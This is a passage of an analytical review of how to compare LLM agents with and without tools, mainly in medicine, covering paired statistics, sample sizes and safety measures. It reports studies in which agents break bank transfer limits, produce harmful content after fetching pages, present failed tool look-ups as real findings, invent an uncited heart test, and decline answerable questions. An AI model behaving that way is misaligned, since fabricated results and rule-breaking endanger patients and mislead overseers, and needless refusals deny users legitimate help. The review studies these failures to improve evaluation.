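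Kapoor and colleagues found that rerunning a model can match an elaborate coding agent, and newer tests have had similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among small models outscored a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tasks, but had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, found that repeated attempts solved more of 216 programming problems than a tool-using agent did at the same cost. Their result depends on an official judge that recognises a correct program among the attempts, which a doctor with two conflicting readings of an X-ray doesn't have.

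Adding a tool to the prompt can make some of a model's right answers wrong and some of its wrong answers right, even if the model never calls the tool. *Nudgeability* (2026) compared answers with and without a tool in the prompt, counting only cases where the model did not call the tool. On one set of multi-step questions, 3% to 21% of right answers became wrong and 10% to 25% of wrong answers became right, depending on the model.

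### Testing whether corrections outnumber harmful flips

Because the same questions appear in both conditions, the results fit in a two-by-two table. These are approximate counts for the chest X-rays, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Right with outline | Wrong with outline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without** | 641 | 66 | 707 |
| **Wrong without** | 94 | 365 | 459 |
| **Total** | 735 | 431 | 1,166 |

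The 1,006 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong don't help to decide which condition is better. Only the other 160 do. If the outline made no difference on average, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With b corrections and c harmful flips, its statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (94 − 66)² / (94 + 66) = 4.9

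This corresponds to p = 0.027, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing 60.6% with 63.0% as if the two conditions used separate groups of questions would give p = 0.23. That test would not detect the difference because it doesn't account for most answers staying the same.

The formula is an approximation, so when few answers change, researchers often use an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. On the endoscopy images, the true outline corrected 25 answers and broke 12, which gives a mid-p value of 0.034. The predicted outline corrected 24 and broke 14, which gives 0.11, so its five-point gain could easily be due to chance.

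When the split between corrected and broken answers is very uneven, far fewer cases are needed to reach statistical significance. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a corrupted tool lowered one agent's accuracy by 35.3 points, with an exact p-value of 0.031. Six broken answers and no corrected ones would give that value, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

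### How many questions a comparison needs

Researchers can use expected flip rates to plan the size of a test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions. Written in terms of the share of corrections p₁ and the share of harmful flips p₂, it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Power is the chance that the test will detect a real difference of the expected size. With flips of 8.1% and 5.7%,

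N = 7.85 × (0.138 − 0.0006) / 0.0006 ≈ 1,900

when the calculation uses unrounded values. The chest X-ray set has 1,166 questions, which gives a power of only about 60%. If the true rates are the observed ones, four in ten repetitions of this test would find no significant difference. With different questions in each condition, researchers would need about 6,400 per condition. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired design typically cut the required number by half.

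The flip rates in a sample-size calculation have to agree with the expected gap in accuracy. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* planned for a gap of 18 points and arrived at 156 cases. In its pilot of 30 cases, only the specialist model was right in seven and only the general one in four, a gap of 10 points. With those rates and the study's stricter significance level, the formula gives more than 400 cases.

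The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Several CT slices from one patient aren't independent, and neither are the statements about each patient in the oncology test. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard and found that four had gaps too small to detect with the number of questions used. Allowing for similarity among questions on the same subject raised the count to six.

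### The same outline drawn in different ways

A segmentation program returns a region, and someone has to decide how to show it to the model. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the same true outlines in 12 styles and compared each with an overlay, which tints the region with a translucent colour. The table shows the change in accuracy for four of the styles, in percentage points.

| Style | Chest X-ray | Endoscopy | CT | Ultrasound |
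|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calipers at the ends of the longest axis | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Enlarged crop without surroundings | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −4.7 |
| Circle around the region | +8.3 | −6.5 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| Contour line only | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Ten of the 11 alternative styles beat the overlay on chest X-rays, but all 11 did worse than it on endoscopy images. A comparison that uses only one style therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the style. The endoscopy result is less certain, because 6 points on 200 images is a net change of only 12 answers, and the researchers don't report how many answers became right and how many became wrong. It is also unclear why marking the length of the lungs should help a model recognise COVID-19. The researchers warn that a drawing can give the model a misleading shortcut.

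TUNE picks a style for each question before the model sees the drawing. On the chest X-rays, this gave 71.8% accuracy without the Critic, compared with 64.1% for the overlay and 70.4% for calipers, the best fixed style. The skill transferred poorly when the system was trained only on the other three types of image, scoring 65.6% on chest X-rays compared with 70.0% for the best fixed style.

Other models are sensitive to presentation too. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) kept the image, question and scoring the same and added boxes, crops, enlargements or contours. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but helped several open models little or not at all. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a marker's colour, size, shape or label could shift accuracy by up to 21%, enough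 to change which model ranked first.

### Gains from fine-tuning and from managing the evidence

TUNE's best-known figure is an average gain of 9.1 points over direct tool use on seven question sets. The comparison is between a fine-tuned system and a model without fine-tuning, so the gain combines two effects. The scores below show each effect separately.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
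| Original model, no tool | 72.9 |
| Original model, predicted outline used directly | 74.3 |
| TUNE's fine-tuned model, no tool | 77.2 |
| Full TUNE | 83.4 |

Fine-tuning added 4.3 points, and managing the evidence added another 6.2. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from two public sets, SLAKE and OMVQA-3k, where it added 9.4 and 12.2 points. On each of the four new sets, fine-tuning added less than 3 points, while managing the evidence added 5.4 to 10.8.

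Results on four of the sets also show how much each step adds when the fine-tuned model stays the same. Using the outline directly raises the average from 78.3% to 79.8%. Choosing the drawing style next adds 3.8 points, and the Critic then adds 2.3. If the Critic comes before the style choice, it adds 2.9 points and the style choice adds 3.2.

Some of the paper's scores can't be subtracted in this way because they come from different data splits. Huang and colleagues compared TUNE with rival systems on splits from CARE, another medical agent, but compared it with direct tool use on their own splits. On OMVQA-3k, GPT-5.6 scores 78.8% without tools in the first comparison and 64.3% with direct tool use in the second. This 14.5-point difference may partly reflect different questions rather than harm from the tool. The four averages above all come from the researchers' own splits.

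### Choosing between the two answers

The model's confidence before a tool call is one clue that could help an agent keep corrections and reject harmful flips. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-Coder-30B reasoning questions with Python and Wikipedia as tools. Where the model initially favoured the right answer more strongly than the tool-based evidence did, 15.2% of cases flipped from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% of other cases. Confident right answers have more room to get worse, but chance alone would have produced fewer than half as many of these flips.

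In one of their cases, the question was how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. The model was 99% sure of the correct option, that both 98,770 and an equivalent formula are right. Python confirmed both, yet the model switched to an option with only the number. The wording around a result also matters. When Zhao and colleagues presented misleading clues as tool results, three models switched about half of such confident answers on average. Adding an instruction that limited the clue's authority reduced this to 19%.

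TUNE's Critic sees both answers and the images. To learn what information it needs, Huang and colleagues took 27 pairs of conflicting answers from the endoscopy set, each with one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The Critic chose correctly in 55.6% of pairs from the text alone, in 63.0% when it also saw the original image, and in 74.1% when it saw the outlined region as well.

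Those percentages are 15, 17 and 20 pairs. The 95% interval is about 55% to 87% for the best result and about 37% to 72% for the text-only result. The two results differ by five pairs, but the researchers don't report how many choices the images corrected and how many they broke. If the images corrected seven and broke two, the mid-p value would be 0.11. If they corrected five and broke none, it would be 0.03. The increase from 17 to 20 pairs, the only one that isolates the effect of the outlined region, wouldn't be significant for any combination of corrected and broken choices.

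The full test is better evidence of whether the Critic can choose between answers at all. Across seven sets, it chose correctly in 79.9% of about 930 pairs with exactly one right answer. It had the images in every case, so this result can't show how much they help. The fair baseline is higher than 50%, because the answer with the outline is right more often than the answer without it. On the endoscopy images, always accepting the answer with the outline would have been right in about 59% of such pairs, compared with 74% for the Critic. On the chest X-rays, the figures are 73% and 76%, so the Critic added little there.

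The Critic was more useful when the tool failed. Huang and colleagues replaced the predicted outlines with random wrong ones on all 2,494 questions. Accuracy fell from 68.2% without a tool to 64.2% when the model used the wrong outlines directly. When TUNE chose the drawing style, accuracy was 63.5% without the Critic and 68.6% with it, about the same as with no tool.

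## What the comparisons show about safety

Counts of corrections and harmful flips treat every wrong answer alike, but mistaking a heart attack for a pulled muscle is far worse than the reverse. Papers on agents use the word "safety" for at least four outcomes:

- **Harmful advice:** the share of a system's statements that could injure a patient who followed them.
- **Missed emergencies:** the share of patients with a time-critical condition for whom the system fails to name it.
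- **Compliance with harmful requests:** the share of dangerous or forbidden requests that the system carries out.
- **Honesty when a tool fails:** the share of failed tool calls after which the system tells the user that the tool didn't work.

A system can do well on some safety measures and badly on others. For example, a model that declines every question never gives harmful advice or helps with a harmful request, but it misses every emergency.

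### How accuracy and dangerous errors can rise together

Suppose 1,000 people go to hospital with chest pain, and 100 of them have a condition that could kill them within hours. The same model diagnoses all 1,000 with and without tools.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 900 other patients | 600 | 720 |
| Correct among the 100 emergencies | 80 | 65 |
| Overall accuracy | 68.0% | 78.5% |
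| Emergencies missed | 20 | 35 |

A model with tools could miss more emergencies if a tool returns a normal result for most patients and the model then stops checking for rarer causes. In this case, tools prevent 120 ordinary errors but add 15 missed emergencies. If one missed emergency is worse than eight ordinary errors (120 / 15), the tools do more harm than good, even though they raise accuracy by more than ten points.

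Real errors also differ in severity. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 469 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists had answered each question independently from the patient's records. The agent made 57 errors (12.2%), and the oncologists' answers differed in meaning on 64 questions (13.6%). But 33 of the agent's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements. If both oncologists made the same mistake, it didn't count as a disagreement, so the comparison may make them look better than they were.

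Accuracy was also a poor predictor of serious errors. The agent agreed with the experts on 86.1% of simple look-ups and 65.1% of questions that required combining many documents, but its rate of clinically significant errors was about the same on both, at 7.0% and 7.8%.

Moll and colleagues also ran the same language model without tools, with as much of each patient's record in the prompt as would fit. It agreed with the experts on 75.8% of questions, compared with 79.6% for the agent. The agent was more accurate, but only its errors were rated for severity, so it is not known whether it makes fewer serious mistakes.

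### Harmful advice from the cancer-care agent

Four clinicians judged 6 of the cancer-care agent's 245 statements (2.4%) harmful. The rate was similar in the 2024 preprint, at 3 of 140 (2.1%). Ferber and colleagues count a statement as harmful if it is wrong and could injure the patient, for example by recommending a suboptimal treatment or one the patient shouldn't have. When the clinicians' votes were tied, the worst grade counted.

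The article gives no such rate for GPT-4 alone. Ferber and colleagues describe its supplementary results as a benchmark of completeness and state that the agent was the only test group. Their comparison therefore can't show whether tools made the advice safer.

Without tools, GPT-4's advice could be more or less harmful than with them. Its wrong assumptions about the state of a cancer could lead to the wrong treatment, but a generic answer avoids the risk of recommending a dangerous drug because it doesn't recommend a particular one.

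Even if both systems had been rated, which one looked safer could depend on whether harmful statements were measured as a share of all statements or as a total. Suppose GPT-4 alone had made 100 statements and 4 were harmful. Its rate would be higher than the agent's, but its total across the 20 patients would be lower, at four rather than six. It would also help to know how many patients had at least one harmful statement, since the agent's six could all concern one patient or be spread over six.

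The study is also too small to compare rare harms. With 245 independent statements from each system, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if GPT-4's rate were at least about 8%, more than three times the agent's. Detecting a fall from 2.4% to 1.2% would take about 1,900 statements per system. Because the statements are grouped by patient, the detectable difference and the required sample are both larger than these figures.

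### Missed emergencies among patients with chest pain

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The agent starts with the patient's complaint, vital signs and history. It then orders examinations, blood tests and scans one at a time, sees the price of each, and receives the patient's recorded result. It gives a diagnosis when it is ready, or after 20 steps at the latest.

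The researchers ran ten open models on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the main diagnosis was an emergency: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, a tear in the aorta or a collapsed lung. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared each answer with the hospital's discharge diagnosis and scored it from 1 to 5. An answer that scores 1 or 2 on an emergency visit counts as a dangerous miss.

| Model | Average score | Emergencies missed (%) |
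|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 25.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 34.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0 |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 45.3 |

Every model missed at least about a quarter of the emergencies. The safety ranking is similar to the score ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.88, partly because the emergencies count towards the average score. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the two rankings differ, and the model with the best score is only third on missed emergencies. Qwen3.8-27B missed 42 emergencies and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

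A comparison with doctors shows more clearly that higher accuracy can come with more missed emergencies. Four emergency doctors from a hospital in Hangzhou worked through the same visits as Qwen3.8-27B, with the same tests available. On one doctor's 63 usable visits, the model was right more often (46.0% against 33.3%) but missed 10 of the 23 emergencies, while the doctor missed 6. On the other three doctors' visits, the model was more accurate and less likely to miss an emergency. The doctors worked with machine-translated records in an unfamiliar system, so these results are weak evidence of how they usually perform.

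### Whether ordering tests prevents missed emergencies

Wu and colleagues ran two controls that most medical studies lack. Each model also diagnosed the same patients once with no test results and once with every recorded result in the prompt. All ten models scored higher with the full record than with no results. When the models had to order the tests themselves, most achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of that gain.

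These controls could show whether tools prevent missed emergencies, but Wu and colleagues report only the controls' average scores. They also limited the model to two sentences of reasoning in the controls, while the agents could reason at every step, so the two setups differed in available computation as well as access to tools.

Ordering the right test seems to help agents diagnose blood clots in the lungs. Agents correctly diagnosed 84% of patients with clots when they ordered a CT scan of the blood vessels, and 44% when they didn't. This may be partly because agents order the scan when they already suspect a clot, and they might have diagnosed it without the scan.

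Test results can also mislead agents. Wu and colleagues found that agents often based a diagnosis on a single value. Some took one normal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as proof that the heart was fine. Others stopped after ruling out a heart attack and never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot or a torn aorta.

In one case, Qwen3.8-27B received a troponin result 39 times the upper limit of normal for a patient on dialysis. It attributed the result to the patient's kidney disease and noted that a rising value would settle the question, but it never repeated the test. It then cited a normal result from another heart test that nobody had done, and concluded that the patient's pain didn't come from the heart. The patient was having a heart attack, which the same model recognised when it had the whole record in its prompt.

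### Calibrating the AI grader against a physician

To check the AI grader, an emergency physician with 12 years of experience scored 400 diagnoses from one model without seeing the grader's scores. Wu and colleagues then revised the grading instructions to bring the grader's scores closer to the physician's.

| | Physician | AI grader before | AI grader after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.48 | 3.16 | 3.45 |
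| Same score as the physician (%) | – | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| Two or more points away (%) | – | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Answers counted as correct (%) | 58.5 | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| Emergencies missed (%) | 29.5 | 28.1 | 27.3 |

The revision almost eliminated the grader's excessive strictness, but large disagreements became more common. Across the three sets of scores, the share of correct answers varied by 12.5 points, while the share of missed emergencies varied by only 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the share of missed emergencies the more robust measure for comparing studies.

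The revised grader scored the physician's misses lower than other emergencies in 91% of possible pairings. This is better evidence than their similar totals that the two identified the same misses, since totals can match even when the cases differ. Agreement may be somewhat worse on new answers, because the researchers revised the grader's instructions and measured the result on the same 400 diagnoses. They also used an earlier grading model for the "before" scores, so the new instructions may not account for all of the change.

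An answer that lists the right emergency only as a secondary diagnosis scores a 3, which doesn't count as a miss. An agent could therefore avoid most misses by adding every dangerous condition to every list of diagnoses. A false-alarm rate among the 261 other patients would reveal this, but the study's four measures don't include one.

### Harmful requests with and without tools

The most direct way to test how tools affect rule-breaking is to give the same model identical prompts with and without tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports such a test of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models handled payments for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments to get around the limit. They could make transfers when they had tools, but otherwise could only reply in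 text.

With tools, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on which of five kinds of prompt it received. Its average was 57% with tools, and it never broke the rules without them. Mistral averaged 35% with tools and about 8% without. Paturi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that tools increase policy violations.

The comparison measures different behaviour in each condition. A text-only model can't make a forbidden transfer, so Yu and colleagues count forbidden advice instead. That count could miss a model that explains the transfer limit correctly but exceeds it when it has to complete a payment. In a closer control, the text-only model would write out the transfers it would make, and researchers would judge them by the same rule as the agent's transfers.

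Some of the reported results also conflict. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but Mistral broke the rules in 18% of text-only runs for two kinds of prompt. For one of those, its rate with tools was also 18%. On another kind of prompt, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs when the bank's software blocked them, and completed them in 41% when the software let them through. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to blocking, but blocking can't explain why so few transfers succeeded when the software blocked nothing.

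The prompts were ordinary business requests that conflicted with a rule, so this experiment tested whether models follow policy under pressure to finish a task. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied requests for harmful content in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open models a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. Each model received either a harmful request or a harmless request to summarise the page, with the same address in both. There were 296 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful.

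The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests. For the harmful ones, the results were as follows.

| Model | Called the tool (%) | Harmful replies after a call (% of calls) | Harmful replies overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 68.7 | 42.6 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 76.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 60.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 51.1 | 32.8 |
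| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 100.0 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 78.2 | 55.7 |

The harm in a request evidently affects whether the models call the tool, but not reliably. Three commercial models also called it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of harmless ones.

Counting only replies that follow a tool call can hide most of the harm. Mistral-7B rarely called the tool, yet two-thirds of its replies were harmful because it usually answered from its own knowledge. Judging safety by the wording of a reply can also mislead, because in about a third of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal.

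On average, 74.5% of replies after a tool call were harmful, compared with about 18% when the model made no call. This gap doesn't show that the fetched page caused the harm, because a model that recognises a harmful request may both skip the call and refuse to answer, so the two groups contain different requests. Measuring the tool's effect would require running the same harmful requests with the tool removed.

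Nawal and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to retrieved documents increased harmful output and chat models became less safe when used as web-browsing agents. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the formatted descriptions of tools are a primary reason agents are less safe, and that these descriptions weaken a model's internal signals for refusing. Unneeded tools also made several models decline harmless questions, so tools can make a model less helpful without making it more cautious about harmful requests.

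### Replies after a tool fails

A tool can fail without reporting an error, for instance by returning an empty list. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) audited 480 runs in which every tool failed this way. Two GPT models and two Llama models received 30 routine office requests, such as looking up a customer's profile, with four types of failure. Singh dropped 84 runs, nearly all from the Llama models, mostly because the agent kept going until it reached its step limit.

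A language model sorted the remaining 396 replies into three groups. In 43.2%, the agent admitted a technical problem. In 56.6%, it treated the empty result as real, which Singh calls fabrication. In one reply (0.25%), it gave a false safety refusal, blaming a restriction that didn't exist.

The fabrication rate probably overstates dishonesty, because it includes replies that no data is available for a user. An empty list from a working database often means that the user has no data, and the agent had no sure way to tell an empty record from a broken tool. The same reply is much more dangerous when a doctor asks about allergies, because "no allergies found" could lead to a harmful prescription. A false privacy refusal is also misleading, but the doctor still knows that the information is missing.

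Singh then repeated the audit with an instruction to prioritise privacy and not to share confidential information. False safety refusals rose to 15 of 380 replies (3.95%), and nine of the 15 concerned medical records. Singh describes this as a 15.6-fold increase. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the original audit found only one such refusal. The true ratio could plausibly be as low as 2 or above 100.

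Some of these refusals may have little to do with the failed tool. A medical record is confidential, so a model with that instruction might withhold it even when the tool works. The audit has no runs with working tools, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### The evidence that tools make answers safer

The best argument that tools improve safety is that they supply the facts needed for a safe answer. Without the scans, GPT-4 sometimes got the state of a patient's cancer wrong, and all ten chest-pain models scored higher when they had the test results. Software around a tool can also enforce a rule that the model tries to break, as the simulated bank did when it blocked forbidden transfers.

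Yu and colleagues, however, found more rule-breaking with tools, and the chest-pain agents sometimes stopped too early after a reassuring result. Singh's audit adds another error, reporting a failed look-up as a finding, which a model without tools can't make. None of these studies compares how often tools prevent dangerous errors with how often they cause them.

The table shows how close each study comes to a matched tool-free control for the outcome it measures.

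| Outcome | Study | Tool-free run of the same model | Safety result for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Ferber and colleagues | GPT-4 alone, with less information | None in the article |
| Serious errors in reading records | Moll and colleagues | Records in the prompt | None |
| Missed emergencies | Wu and colleagues | No test results, or all of them in the prompt | None, only average scores |
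| Breaking a rule | Yu and colleagues | Same prompts and rules | Forbidden advice instead of forbidden transfers |
| Harmful requests | Nawal and colleagues | None in the main comparison | None |
| Honesty after a tool fails | Singh | None | None |

Only Yu and colleagues report a safety result for the same model with and without tools, and they count a different behaviour in each condition. These studies therefore do not directly support the claim that tools make answers safer, and they only weakly support the claim that tools make models less safe.

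For three of the outcomes, researchers could get better evidence without rerunning any model. Wu and colleagues already have a score for every answer in their two controls, so they could calculate how many emergencies each model missed. Moll and colleagues could have a haematologist rate the tool-free model's errors, and Ferber and colleagues could have clinicians rate GPT-4's answers for harm.

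## How to design a fair comparison

The table lists the main comparisons discussed so far. "Same inputs" means both systems received the same question, images and documents, apart from what the agent's tools returned. An interface control is a run that helps separate the effect of calling a tool from the effect of its output.

| Comparison | Same backbone | Same inputs | Interface control | Grader | Question it can answer |
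|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG agent against Gemini, PULSE and GEM | No | Unclear | None | Gemini | Which of these systems to deploy |
| ChemCrow against GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | None | Chemists and GPT-4 | What tools add |
| ChemAgent against its own backbone | Yes | Yes | None | Known answers | What tools add |
| Cancer-care agent against GPT-4 | Yes | No | None | Clinicians who knew the system | Whether to deploy the agent or GPT-4 with the case text only |
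| CT questions, Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Yes, but one run had no image | Measurements in the prompt | Exact match | What tools add, and roughly what calling them adds |
| Clinical calculators | Yes | Yes | None | Known answers | What tools add |
| BeyondBench puzzles | Yes | Yes | None | Known answers | What tools add |
| School arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Format and no-op runs | Known answers | What tools add, and what calling them costs |
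| TUNE, outlines on medical images | Yes, but not the same training in the headline figure | Yes | None | Exact match | What an outline adds |
| Molecule questions | Yes | Yes | No-op tool, and report in the prompt | Exact match | All three |

Most of these studies used the same backbone model with and without tools. Far fewer controlled for the interface, and none of the medical studies included a true no-op tool, which the model can call but which does nothing. Only the molecule test can answer all three questions.

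### Giving rivals the same tools

Researchers can also give the same tools to a rival agent. This shows whether an agent's other features improve on a plain model with the same tools, but it doesn't measure what the tools add. Three studies from 2026 did this or something similar with heart data.

*EchoMERIT* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about ultrasound films of the heart. Its tools include neural networks that estimate measurements from the films, a formula calculator and a set of guideline rules. The agent also has written advice drawn from patients in the training data, a program that checks each answer for mistakes such as wrong units, and a corrector for measurement errors. The paper compares the agent with four video models without tools and three language models that have the same tools but not the advice, checker or corrector.

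The main test has 242 questions about 48 patients. The tools don't cover 32 of the questions, and the only correct response to those is to decline.

| System | Correct answers (%) | Unsupported questions declined (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, video, no tools | 31.4 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, video, no tools | 30.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, video, no tools | 21.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, video, no tools | 17.8 | 9 |
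| Qwen3-8B, text only, no tools | 17.4 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 56.6 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools and additions | 69.8 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with tools | 64.0 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with tools and additions | 69.8 | 32 |

The three Qwen3-8B rows are the most useful because the backbone stays the same. Tools raise the score by 39 points, and EchoMERIT's additions raise it by another 13. Some of the 39 points come from access to the films, since Qwen3-8B accepts only text and could not use them without tools.

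A test of refusals should always report how often a system declines questions it could have answered, as well as how often it declines unsupported ones. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 9 of the 32 unsupported questions, but it also declined 103 of the 210 that could be answered from the examination. When Liang and colleagues gave it more frames and a full description of what the examination covers, it declined all 32 unsupported questions and 155 of the 210 answerable ones.

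Liang and colleagues' preferred measure, strict accuracy, counts an answer to a supported question only if it cites a relevant tool output, which a model without tools can't do. The effect is clearest on 500 questions that supply the patient's measurements as text. Qwen3-8B answered 64.4% of these correctly without tools and 78.4% with tools, a gain of 14 points. Under strict accuracy, the scores are 4.8% and 73.0%, a gain of 68 points. Strict accuracy therefore can't measure what tools add, though it is a reasonable way to compare agents whose answers a doctor has to check.

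Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EchoAgent*, gave their own toolkit to GPT-5. One task was to sort patients into three grades by how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. GPT-5 got 30% right without tools, no better than guessing, and 68% with them. EchoAgent, which uses Qwen3-VL-Plus, got 80%. Its 12-point lead over GPT-5 with the same tools combines two differences, which a run of Qwen3-VL-Plus with the toolkit alone (73%) can separate:

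80 − 68 = (73 − 68) + (80 − 73) = 5 + 7

Changing the backbone accounts for 5 points, and EchoAgent's knowledge base and coordinating software account for 7. The test set has about 100 patients, so either figure could be due to chance.

The other task was MIMIC-EchoQA, a public set of 622 multiple-choice questions about heart ultrasound. The toolkit raised GPT-5's score from 38.1% to 57.4%, figures calculated from its results for each part of the heart. Liang and colleagues found that always choosing option B also scores 57.4%, because the correct answers are unevenly spread over the options. If both teams kept the options in their original order, GPT-5 with the toolkit got as many questions right (357) as it would have by always choosing B without watching the ultrasound videos.

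GPT-5 improved by 19 points, but part of that gain could come from choosing the common answers more often. Always choosing the same letter could not produce a score as high as EchoAgent's 79.4%. In Liang and colleagues' own runs on these questions, MedGemma scored 54.0% without tools and beat every agent, partly because the agents declined 54 questions that their tools don't cover.

*CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that identifies abnormal heart rhythms in recordings made during surgery. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-72B, and one of the five baselines is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the vision model of the same family and size. The agent scored 0.449 and the vision model 0.160 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common rhythms equal weight. Oh and colleagues argue that, because the two models are so closely matched, this gap reflects how the agent is built rather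 than which model it runs on.

But the agent also contains a 7-billion-parameter model that Oh and colleagues trained on about 127,000 labelled recording segments. That model scored 0.393 using only the ECG, so it could account for about four-fifths of the gap. A fairer comparison would give Qwen2.5-VL-72B the trained model's reading in its prompt.

The grading was more careful than in the ECG-Agent study. The AI grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was not one of the competing models. Two cardiologists also graded the answers for 20 of the 65 patients without knowing which system wrote each one. Both the cardiologists and the AI grader ranked the agent first on diagnosis, significance and treatment. But the top grade for a treatment plan required a correct citation, which favoured the agent because only it could search the guidelines. This can't explain its lead on diagnosis, where citations didn't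 count.

The average score also doesn't show a serious weakness in the agent. For the nine patients who mainly had ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, the AI grader gave the agent 8.3 out of 24, compared with 13.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.7 for GPT-4o. Nine patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result shows why a study should choose its safety measures in advance.

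### A protocol for a new comparison

These steps combine the controls from the studies above.

1. **State the question.** Decide whether the test is meant to choose a system to deploy, to measure what tools add to a model, or to measure what calling them adds beyond their output. Name the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. **Fix the backbone.** Use the same version, settings and instructions for reasoning in every run. If the agent has had extra training, train a tool-free copy on the same cases.
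3. **Run the direct answer.** The model gets the question and any images, and reasons before it answers.
4. **Run the equal-budget direct answer.** The model still has no tools but may use as much computation as the agent, for instance by answering several times.
5. **Run the no-op tool.** The model can call a tool that states plainly that it has no information. The instructions must allow the model to answer anyway, which the school arithmetic test apparently did not.
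6. **Put the tool outputs in the prompt.** The model gets the outputs that the right calls would return, along with everything it had in the direct run.
7. **Run the real tools.** Record how often the model calls them, since an agent that stops calling its tools can still produce plausible answers.
8. **Run the oracle tools.** They have the same names and format as the real tools but return true values.
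9. **Include questions that need no tool.** Add some that no system can answer from the material, and check what a fixed guess would score.
10. **Blind the grader.** Put all answers in the same plain format, and don't require citations that only one system can supply. Check for length bias with the methods described earlier.
11. **Register the safety outcomes.** Before the test, write down which errors count as dangerous and how to count them in every run, including the tool-free ones.
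12. **Analyse by question and by patient.** Compare the runs question by question with McNemar's test, and calculate the margins of error by patient. Liang and colleagues did the second of these for their intervals, but their p-values treat 242 questions about 48 patients as independent.

The total gain from tools then splits into three parts, where S is the score in each run:

S(real tools) − S(direct) = [S(equal budget) − S(direct)] + [S(outputs in prompt) − S(equal budget)] + [S(real tools) − S(outputs in prompt)]

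The three brackets measure, in order, the effect of extra computation, the value of the information from the tools, and the effect of letting the model choose its own tool calls. The middle bracket is approximate because the run with tool outputs in the prompt usually uses less computation than the equal-budget run.

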